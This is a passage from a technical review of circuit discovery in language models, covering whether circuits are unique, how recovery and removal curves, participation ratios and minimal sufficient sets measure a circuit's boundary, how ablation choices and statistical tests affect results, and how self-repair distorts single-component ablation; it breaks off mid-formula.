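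Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that low-overlap circuits should be common. Their argument assumes that each removable part adds a fixed amount to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of what its parts add. If there are more possible subsets of parts than distinguishable sums, at least two subsets must produce almost the same output. With enough subsets, some matching pair will also have little overlap. If the right answer leads by more than twice the possible error, both circuits will output it.

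The last step needs the extra assumption that each circuit's logits are close to the full model's. The counting argument shows only that two circuits resemble each other, so both could be equally wrong. Transformers are also far from additive when most of their connections are missing.

The guarantee of a match also depends on the number of prompts. The proof treats the outputs of heads and MLPs as the removable parts, and GPT-2 small has 156 of these, so there are at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. If each logit has about 1,000 (roughly 2¹⁰) distinguishable values, 16 logits allow about 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. With two logits per prompt, the guarantee therefore fails at eight prompts. Counting GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 individual connections instead would extend it only to about 1,600 prompts. The argument makes non-uniqueness plausible, especially on small test sets, but doesn't prove it for a whole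 task.

### Different circuits and the same computation

Two circuits can share few connections and still carry out the same computation in slightly different ways. This is the main reply to Chen and colleagues, and Bayat Makou and colleagues support it with 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The task was to copy a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. They ran separate searches for four bands of token frequency and a mixed control.

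If the model had a special mechanism for rare tokens, the connections found only with rare tokens should help mainly with those tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by adding each band's own connections to the set that appeared in all five conditions. The improvement on the other conditions was 81–97% as large as on the band itself, depending on the model. The researchers call the misleading differences phantom specialisation.

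The circuits also shared a substantial core. In every model except the smallest, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Many of the heads in this core belonged to a well-known copying mechanism, in which some heads record the preceding token and others use that record to find what came next. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, depending on a cue, and their tests correctly detected separate mechanisms.

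There is good evidence that the model copies rare and common tokens in much the same way, but this evidence is weaker as a general answer to non-uniqueness. All the perfect XOR circuits would pass a transfer test because they give the same answers, even if they calculate them differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues went further by swapping the model's internal state between frequency bands. In all models except the smallest, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time. This shows that the states are compatible, but it doesn't show which connections produced them.

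The choice of ablation also limits the comparison with Chen and colleagues. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly ablated connections by substituting activations from another input. When they used zeros instead, the accuracy of circuits in the three largest models fell to near chance. Their circuits depend on some background activity from the rest of the model, whereas Chen and colleagues selected circuits that could work without it.

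### When the circuits do not agree

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reports a case where the reply fails. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the indirect-object circuit under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code, varying the search method, the form of ablation, the score, the size threshold and the prompts. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late layers.

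Mahale also compared what the circuits did, to test whether they were versions of one mechanism. Pairs of circuits disagreed about 40% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

These circuits are therefore not interchangeable, but their differences are poor evidence that GPT-2 contains thousands of valid mechanisms. The full model gets almost every prompt right, so circuits that reproduced its behaviour would also agree on almost every prompt. These circuits disagree more often than that, so many of them must be unfaithful. About a third had only ten connections, and just over half were accepted on a score for how much removing them damages the output, which does not test whether they can do the task. Mahale has shown that common settings produce contradictory accounts of one model, but that could happen even if the model had a single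 circuit and the searches failed to find it.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tests every subset of a small group of neurons, which avoids uncertainty about the search. The prompts are two-step questions. One goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. In most cases this made the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", more likely than the final one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

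Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For some of the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

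Additive effects could largely explain why separate subsets of neurons can each change the answer. Suppose 12 neurons can each reduce the lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons are enough, so the group contains three separate subsets that change the answer. If the lead is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two such subsets must share at least four. Only the lead differs between the two cases; the network is the same, and all 12 neurons contribute equally. Summing the effects of individual neurons predicted the measured effects of subsets fairly well, with an R² of 0.84–0.90.

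When many components make small, similar contributions, many different subsets of them can meet any threshold set below the full effect. This makes a distributed circuit harder to distinguish from the absence of a single circuit. The choice among these subsets is arbitrary, but how much each component contributes is still definite. The stronger view, that there is no single circuit, needs evidence of alternatives that perform different computations, as the two XOR algorithms do. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Yavuz has shown this for a language model.

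### What a boundary can still mean

If several circuits qualify, defining the circuit as the parts they all share often leaves too little to do the task. In the largest Pythia model that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. Adding more circuits can only shrink this shared core, and one poor search can remove an important connection from it.

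A core of connections that appear in most circuits is more useful, as the 99% recovery shows, but which connections are in the core depends on which searches a researcher includes. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a second search method chose sets that overlapped with the first by only 28–60%, so the connections that appear in most runs of one method may partly reflect that method's biases.

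Another option is to describe the whole family of circuits. A researcher would report how often each component appears, which components can replace one another and which combinations always fail. Some claims can hold for the whole family. In nine of the questions that Yavuz tested, for example, any two subsets that changed the answer shared at least one neuron. Membership in the circuit becomes a matter of degree, with some parts in every circuit and others in only a few.

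Coarser units may also give a more stable boundary. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from the components in the strict core, accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.99 across the models, compared with 0.12 to 0.62 when they kept only the selected connections. A claim about which components take part may therefore hold even if a claim about their exact connections fails. For brackets, the finding of 24 stack directions in Pythia-1B could be sound even if the model writes to them by several routes.

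How much uniqueness matters also depends on the explanation's purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a model. For example, amplifying either of the two separate groups of heads in Pythia-6.9b corrects its bracket errors, so either group is enough for that purpose. Explaining how the unmodified model closes brackets requires more, including an account of what the heads outside the chosen group normally contribute.

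## How the boundary of a mechanism can be measured

Any claim about where a circuit ends depends on a measurement. Four useful ones are the recovery curve, the removal curve, the participation ratio and the smallest sufficient set. They can give different sizes for the same circuit, because a set of components may be enough to produce a behaviour without including everything the behaviour normally depends on. All four also depend on choices about ablation and scoring that can look like minor details.

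### Recovery curves

A recovery curve plots the behaviour a model retains against the number of components kept. The researcher ranks the components by importance, keeps the top few, ablates the rest and records the score, then repeats this with more components. To make scores comparable across tasks, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, rescale them:

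faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model (faithfulness 1) and ∅ is the model with everything ablated (faithfulness 0).

Suppose five components each contribute a fifth of the behaviour. The curve of behaviour against number of components rises by 0.2 with each one until it reaches 1, then stays flat. This sharp bend, or knee, suggests a boundary at five components. If 100 components contribute 1% each, the curve is a steady slope and the boundary depends entirely on the threshold. A threshold of 80% of the behaviour gives 80 components, and a threshold of 95% gives 95.

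Real circuits can fall between these extremes. In Gao and Gao's study of in-context learning, 14 heads carried half of a change in the answer and 46 carried 80%. The first 14 averaged about 3.6% each, and the next 32 about 0.9% each. Contributions shrink as more heads are included, but these two data points don't show a cutoff where they stop.

The curve's shape also depends on the ranking. A poor ranking scatters the important components among unimportant ones, which makes the curve rise gradually even when the circuit is compact. It can also put a knee in the wrong place. If five components work only as a group and the last of them is ranked 60th, faithfulness stays near 0 until the researcher keeps 60 components. A knee is therefore good evidence that a set of that size is enough, but not that it is the smallest such set. Leaving out components that work against the right answer can also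 push the curve above 1.

### The area scores in MIB

Mueller and colleagues reduce the whole curve to two numbers, so that no single threshold decides which method looks best. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections, then:

CPR = area under f(k), from k = 0 to k = 1

CMD = area between f(k) and the line f = 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards methods for finding components that help with the task, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, also counts a circuit outperforming the model as an error, and 0 is best. CMD is better suited to explaining how the model works, because a full explanation includes the components that push against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and join the points with straight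 lines.

On the indirect-object task, the best methods had a CMD of 0.02 or less in all four language models. For the harder set of school science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the best score was 0.18. A curve that rose in a straight line to 1 at 36% of the connections and then stayed there would get that score. The science questions may need more of the model, or the methods may rank its connections less well. We cannot tell from the score which explanation is right, and Mueller and colleagues designed it to compare search methods rather than individual circuits.

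Random rankings scored 0.75 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the same score a method would get if its circuits recovered none of the behaviour at any measured size up to half of the connections. Keeping a large share of a model's connections at random may therefore preserve almost none of the behaviour, so random circuits are an easy baseline to beat.

The area scores are also insensitive to differences between small circuits, because sizes above 20% of the connections take up 80% of the horizontal axis. If one curve rises steadily to 1 at 1% of the connections and another does so at 5%, their CMD scores are about 0.005 and 0.025, a difference of only 0.02 even though the second circuit is five times larger. The curve itself is more informative for questions about boundaries, preferably with size on a logarithmic scale.

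### Removal curves

A removal curve plots how much of a behaviour an intact model loses as the researcher ablates more of its components. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, measured such curves for induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B should predict B when A appears again. Xu ranked heads by selectivity, the attention a head gives to the earlier B divided by what it would give if it spread its attention evenly, and then set the outputs of all heads above a chosen selectivity to zero.

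Xu reports the results as percentages of 2,000 test sequences. The table converts them to numbers of sequences.

| Model | Correct before removal | Correct after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 81 | 5 with 3 heads removed, 1 with 6, 0 with 11 |
| OLMo 1B | 20 | 1 with 2 heads removed |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 96 | 0 with 4 heads removed |
| Pythia 410M | 74 | 17 with 3 heads removed, 2 with 8, 0 with 11 |

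In Pythia 1B, removing three heads eliminated 94% of the behaviour, removing six eliminated 99%, and removing eleven eliminated all of it. In OLMo 1B, removing two heads eliminated 95%, and removing more made almost no difference. Xu concludes that OLMo 1B relies on two highly specialised heads, while Pythia 1B spreads the task over at least six heads that also have other roles.

The small number of correct sequences makes the contrast less convincing. Even before any heads were removed, all four models got less than 5% of the sequences right. In Pythia 1B, the difference between removing six heads and removing eleven is one sequence out of 2,000. The results are good evidence that a few heads matter a great deal, but very weak evidence about where the tail of the curve ends. A score such as the logit difference would help, because it can keep changing after the number of correct answers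 has reached zero.

A removal curve can also reach zero before the researcher has removed the whole circuit, because breaking any necessary step is enough to stop the behaviour. When Xu removed eight of the previous-token heads that Pythia 1B's induction heads depend on, accuracy again fell to zero, although none of the eight was an induction head. The point where a removal curve flattens therefore marks the boundary of the kind of component being ranked, not of the whole mechanism.

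### The participation ratio

The participation ratio turns a list of importance scores into an effective number of components. If the scores are s₁ to sₙ, then:

participation ratio = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Squaring gives large scores more weight in the denominator, so a few dominant components produce a low ratio. The scores in each row of this table add up to 1.

| Scores | Sum of squares | Participation ratio |
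|---|---|---|
| One of 0.91 and nine of 0.01 | 0.829 | 1.2 |
| Ten of 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| One of 0.5 and 500 of 0.001 | 0.2505 | 4.0 |

The measure works as intended in the first two rows. Ten components take part in each case, but in the first row a single component produces nearly all of the effect. The third row shows the main weakness. Half of the effect comes from 500 small components, yet the ratio is only 4, which might suggest a compact circuit. Keeping only the top four components would recover just over half of the behaviour.

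Mixed signs also distort the ratio. Two components with scores of 1 and −1 have a ratio of 0, so researchers should use absolute values if some components oppose the answer. But absolute values turn measurement noise into apparent contributions. Suppose one component has a score of 0.9 and 1,000 irrelevant ones have measured scores of 0.001 or −0.001 by chance. Taking absolute values raises the ratio from about 1 to about 4.5.

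The participation ratio gives a circuit's size but doesn't identify which components belong to it. It also depends on how the model is divided into components, since splitting one component into ten equal parts raises the ratio from 1 to 10. The ratio also leaves out any redundancy that the original scores missed. Xu uses the same name for a different quantity, an entropy-based estimate of how many directions a single head's output varies along.

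### The smallest sufficient set

He and colleagues define the size of a circuit as a minimum. For a set of components S, let μ(S) be the probability that copying the activations of S from another prompt makes the model give that prompt's answer. For a threshold τ:

M(τ) = the size of the smallest S for which μ(S) is greater than τ

This definition doesn't depend on a ranking, but finding the minimum means testing many combinations. He and colleagues calculated the success rates of all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in each of six GPT-2 models, using 2,048 pairs of prompts. At a threshold of 90%, OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of five retrained versions needed two. They also checked pairs drawn from all 144 heads and found none that was enough in the original model and exactly one in each of the others.

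The result is a whole number, so it can jump when the network has hardly changed. If the success rate of the best pair falls from 90.1% to 89.9%, the circuit grows from two heads to three. At a threshold of 95%, He and colleagues saw the circuit in one language model go from two heads to three and back over the second half of training.

Estimating a success rate near the threshold takes a lot of data. The number of tests needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the success rate and the threshold, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number of tests. The usual practice is to test every candidate set on one batch of prompts and accept a size if any set passes. When He and colleagues placed the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, this procedure wrongly accepted the size 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Testing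 more candidates makes it more likely that one passes by chance.

He and colleagues also separate two claims that are combined in a single number. Showing that three heads are enough takes one successful set of three, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every individual head and every pair. In seven larger language models, ruling out all the individual heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. He and colleagues could establish both claims at the same size in only six of 16 combinations of model and task.

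Most published circuit sizes are therefore better read as upper limits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes extra training that concentrates a behaviour into fewer connections. Seven of the resulting indirect-object circuits were small enough to test every subset, and even among these, five contained a smaller faithful subset.

### How the replacement value changes the size

Ablation is supposed to show what a model loses without a component. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that ablation can harm the model's performance in two ways. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, because later components process the replacement value as if it described the input, even though it may conflict with the other information they receive.

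To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the component set to a, intact model)

L measures the difference between the two models' predictions. Because a* is the same for every input, it carries no information about any particular input. No other replacement chosen independently of the input gives a lower average L, so Li and Janson attribute any extra loss under zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing.

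They compared ablation methods on individual heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. This suggests that most of the importance the other three methods assigned to a typical component came from the replacement value. Some of the small effects that make a circuit look diffuse could also come from the replacement value.

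Optimal ablation is biased in the other direction. It picks a constant using the task's own prompts, so the constant can supply anything the prompts have in common. If every prompt in a bracket dataset ends where a closing bracket is due, the constant could help the model predict some closing bracket, though not the right type for each string. Components that detect when a bracket should close would then seem unimportant.

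Choosing a replacement value also means choosing what counts as part of the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. It belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which removes the positions, but not under resample ablation, which leaves them unchanged. Three search algorithms had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it with the same kind of ablation that the algorithms used.

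The same choice affected the eight layer 0 heads in Pythia-1B, which seemed much more important under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Researchers have a reason to use zeros if they want the circuit to include the parts that recognise the general situation, but they should use values from other bracket strings if they want only the parts that separate one bracket string from another.

More recent results suggest that small circuits are especially sensitive to the type of ablation. In *Circuit Condensation*, every connection outside the circuit carries activations from a corrupted prompt. With average activations instead, circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, although one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that worked under several kinds of ablation generally kept most of the model. This makes sense because a smaller circuit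 leaves more of the network running on replacement values.

The baseline can also change the ranking on which a curve is based. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well single ablations identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing gives 0.5. Single ablations scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values, 0.70 with random noise and 0.75 with averages.

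A search method may also score well partly because the test uses the same kind of replacement value as the search. Mueller and colleagues evaluated all their circuits with activations from a contrasting prompt. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, one fast search method had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with such activations, but 0.28 with averages and 0.29 with optimal constants. The circuits from the last two searches may score well when tested with the values used to find them, but a test with only one kind of replacement value can't show this.

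### Connections, averages and search order

A circuit defined as a set of connections should be tested by keeping only those connections. A test that keeps a component with all its outgoing connections also preserves routes that the search did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Size comparisons have a related problem. Mueller and colleagues count a component as all its outgoing connections, so selecting a single head adds many connections to the total even if the task uses only one. Under this rule, a fast method had a CMD of 0.03 in GPT-2 small when it selected connections and 0.36 when it selected whole components.

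Miller and colleagues tested how much the ablation method affects the score of the 26-head indirect-object circuit. The original score of 87% came from ablating whole components at selected token positions, using average values. Ablating connections instead raised the score substantially, and the median was well over 100% when the ablation was also specific to token positions. Using resampled values or ablating at every position lowered the score, and some combinations gave scores below 0%. The proposed circuit was the same throughout, so a researcher who had started with a different test might have drawn its boundary elsewhere.

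The score also depends on whether percentages are calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Averaging first gives 3 for both, a score of 100%. Calculating the percentages first gives 200% and 80%, an average of 140%. Miller and colleagues also found substantially higher scores on real data when they calculated percentages first. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit and the model behave differently on many prompts.

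Automated searches add another source of variation. One widely used algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal changes the result by less than a set threshold. Each decision depends on what the search has already deleted, so the order in which it tests connections matters. When Chen and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and changed only the order of the heads within each layer, the resulting circuits varied substantially. They also ran a gradient-based method that has no random steps, and its circuit still changed when they changed the names in the prompts, although the names are irrelevant to the task.

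### Statistical tests and random controls

Formal tests can show whether a proposed circuit meets a stated standard. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) develops three strict tests and applies them to six published circuits.

The equivalence test compares the circuit and the full model on one example at a time. If they are equivalent, each should score higher on about half of the examples. Shi and colleagues allowed a margin of 10 percentage points, so a circuit fails if there is clear evidence that it beats the model on fewer than 40% or more than 60% of examples. Because the test ignores the size of the differences, a circuit that is very slightly worse on every example fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass.

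The independence test removes the circuit and compares the remaining model's scores with the full model's. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, the two sets of scores should be statistically independent. Any dependence between them means that some information about the task lies outside the circuit.

For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues remove one connection from the circuit and measure the average change in score. They then add random paths to the circuit and do the same with connections in those paths. The original connection is unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than removing these presumably irrelevant ones.

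| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation, in a small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for choosing a later year, with little effect on faithfulness. Every head in the indirect-object circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' looser minimality criterion, so whether a circuit counts as minimal depends on the exact definition.

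Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. A circuit passes when the test finds no significant departure from the ideal, so passing is easier with fewer examples. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real departure.

They also offer a more flexible test that compares a circuit with random ones of a chosen size. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Even at that size, random circuits usually omit something important. If each connection has a 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit contains a particular set of 26 connections only about 6% of the time. This test can show that not every circuit of the chosen size would do, but it can't show that the boundary is in the right place.

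Removal tests also need controls. In the condensed indirect-object circuits from *Circuit Condensation*, cutting the circuit's connections lowered median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. Components in different layers can differ greatly in importance, so Xu also matched the number of heads removed from each layer. In OLMoE, removing four random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%, nearly three quarters of the drop caused by removing the induction heads.

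One random control set is not enough, because results can vary so much between sets that a single one could make almost any circuit look specific or unspecific. For the 11-head version of the Pythia 1B circuit, Xu's first matched set raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight more sets gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28.30%, with an average of 8.02%. Xu could not find a consistent explanation.

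Removal controls can also go wrong because of the replacement value. Shi and colleagues found that replacing the entire model's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the indirect-object circuit's activations. The effect did not appear when the replacement values were zeros. Spoofing is a possible reason, because replacing only the circuit mixes information from two prompts, whereas replacing everything keeps the model consistent with the corrupted prompt.

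### What a boundary claim should report

A claim about a circuit's size should come with the whole recovery curve and, if possible, a removal curve for the same ranking. Readers can then see whether a small change in the threshold would move the boundary by one component or by fifty. The claim should also name the unit, the replacement value, the token positions and the score. Repeating the curves with at least two replacement values would show whether a knee in the curve is a property of the network or only of one kind of ablation.

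The test inputs should be different from those used in the search. A search that ranks hundreds of components will favour some that did well by chance, and those will probably do well again if tested on the same prompts. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set whose indirect-object prompts contain new names and objects. For brackets, the new strings should include different lengths and depths, since a circuit may depend on a pattern that only short strings share. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further for some simpler networks by removing a component only after proving that the circuit still meets the chosen standard throughout a continuous neighbourhood of inputs. The proof covers only that neighbourhood and only the case where the removed components' values are replaced with zero.

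Researchers should report uncertainty about a circuit's size as well as its score. They can repeat the search on different samples of prompts and in different orders, then give the range of sizes. The upper and lower limits need separate evidence, as He and colleagues show. For a bracket circuit, a researcher might report that 12 to 15 heads recover 90% of the logit difference on new strings when the other heads' outputs are replaced with resampled values, that 20 to 28 do so when they are replaced with averages, and that the search has ruled out only sets of one or two heads.

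## When removing parts one at a time misleads

Much of the evidence that a mechanism is spread out comes from ablating components one at a time. The separate losses add up to the mechanism's total effect only if each component contributes the same amount regardless of the others. This test makes components that can replace one another look unimportant, and it attributes the whole behaviour to each component in a group that only works together.

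### Parts that replace each other and parts that need each other

Suppose a behaviour scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, and two components, A and B, feed a third, C, which produces the answer. In an OR arrangement, C works if either A or B works. Removing A costs nothing because B is still running, and removing B costs nothing because A is. In an AND arrangement, C needs both, so removing either one costs everything. The interaction term measures how far the single losses are from the joint one:

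interaction = loss from removing both − (loss from removing A + loss from removing B)

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The effects of single ablations add up to the right total only in the last row. In the OR case they suggest that there is no mechanism, and in the AND case they add up to twice the whole behaviour.

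Partial redundancy can make a compact mechanism look diffuse. Suppose A and B together supply 0.8 of a behaviour, either one alone would supply 0.75, and ten minor components add 0.02 each. Removing A or B alone reduces the behaviour by 0.05, and removing a minor component reduces it by 0.02. The participation ratio of these twelve losses is 10, so the effect seems to be shared almost evenly, even though removing A and B together reduces the behaviour by 0.8.

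Removing several parts together can cause a larger loss than removing any one of them even when the parts are not redundant, because their separate effects add up. For example, Gao and Gao's model lost 0.74 nats without twenty of its reader heads, which could be the sum of twenty independent effects averaging 0.037 nats.

Removing parts in pairs can mislead too. If any one of three components is enough for the task, removing one or two of them causes no loss. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the loss from removing a group equals the sum of the losses from removing each component alone, plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. In this example, the three-way term accounts for the entire loss from removing all three components. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so checking every combination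 soon becomes impractical.

### What each direction of patching finds

Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run, and denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda work out which parts each method finds in the two arrangements.

| Arrangement | Found by noising one part | Found by denoising one part |
|---|---|---|
| AND | A, B and C | C only |
| OR | C only | A, B and C |

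In the AND case, denoising A does not restore the answer because B is still corrupted. In the OR case, noising A does not break the answer because B is still clean. Both methods find C in either case because everything passes through it. Ordinary ablation behaves like noising, so it misses parts that can replace each other.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already contains the results of the earlier steps. A successful denoising patch can therefore make a circuit look smaller than it is.

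Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the effects of noising and denoising every head in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Their corrupted prompts were sentences with three unrelated names. Denoising the strongest Name Mover, head 9 in layer 9, raised the logit difference by 2.58, but noising it lowered the difference by only 0.29. The head ranked first by denoising and twelfth by noising. The nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads showed the opposite pattern, with all nine ranking among the top 26 heads by noising but only one by denoising.

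These early heads form AND arrangements with the S-Inhibition Heads that use their output. All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition Head and an early head interacted negatively, with values from −0.004 to −0.503. A large gap between a head's noising and denoising effects is therefore a useful sign that its importance depends on other parts, but it doesn't identify those parts.

The size of the gap depends on how much changing the prompt affects the component's output, how much it affects the rest of the model, and how nonlinear the later layers are. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. Using very similar prompts makes the two methods' rankings more similar, but it also makes some heads look unimportant. With swapped names, noising would leave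 all four Induction Heads out of the top 26.

Planted circuits can be a poor test of methods that remove one part at a time. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 transformers compiled from known programs and found almost no interaction between parts in 99 of them, because each operation reads only the variables it needs. Such a method may therefore recover these circuits perfectly and still miss parts of a circuit learned in training.

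### Backup and erasure

The indirect-object circuit was an early example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablation. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, might explain the circuit's backup heads. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it could still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

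McGrath and colleagues gave their model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time. They compared the resulting drop in the logit of the model's top answer with the layer's direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to that logit. The drop should be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation also deprives later layers of information, but it was often smaller. In their examples, after they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

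Suppose component A adds 1 to the right answer's score. In the erasure case, a second component subtracts 0.7 whenever A is running. In the backup case, it does nothing while A is running and adds 0.7 when A is removed.

| | Erasure | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the intact model | 0.3 | 1 |
| Score without A | 0 | 0.7 |
| Loss from removing A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss from removing the second component | −0.7 | 0 |
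| Loss from removing both | 0.3 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Removing A lowers the score by far less than A's direct effect, whether the second component is a backup for A or erases A's output. The interaction between the two components is also the same in both cases, but only a backup keeps the behaviour going after A is removed. An experimenter can tell the cases apart by removing the second component alone, which raises the score if it was erasing A's output and changes nothing if it was a backup.

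Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was found for many late heads in several families of models. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

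Some of this repair involves no other head or MLP. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final state by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the state smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. If r is the old size divided by the new one, then with no other change:

change in logit = (r − 1) × old logit + r × change in direct effect

With an old logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and r equal to 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling can account for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough. In one head they examined closely, zero ablation increased the scale on every token tested, while resample ablation increased it on 91% of tokens.

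They traced another part of the repair to neurons that erase less after the ablation. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the final MLP restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible often differed between prompts, so removing one fixed set of them would not reliably stop the repair.

Rushing and Nanda think that circuit analysis can often work despite this problem, because a few components have effects large enough to stand out even after partial repair. They acknowledge that borderline components may be misclassified. This is less reassuring for a diffuse circuit, where most components are borderline. If repair hides 70% of each effect, a head with a large effect is still visible, but dozens of small contributors may fall below the threshold.

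### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is usually the release of an opposition that was already present, and that the amount released depends on how far the ablation moves a component, a distance that standard methods do not control. They tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters on judging statements true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict.

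If a core neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, Ahmad and colleagues set it to:

value at dose λ = (a + a′) / 2 + λ × (a − a′) / 2

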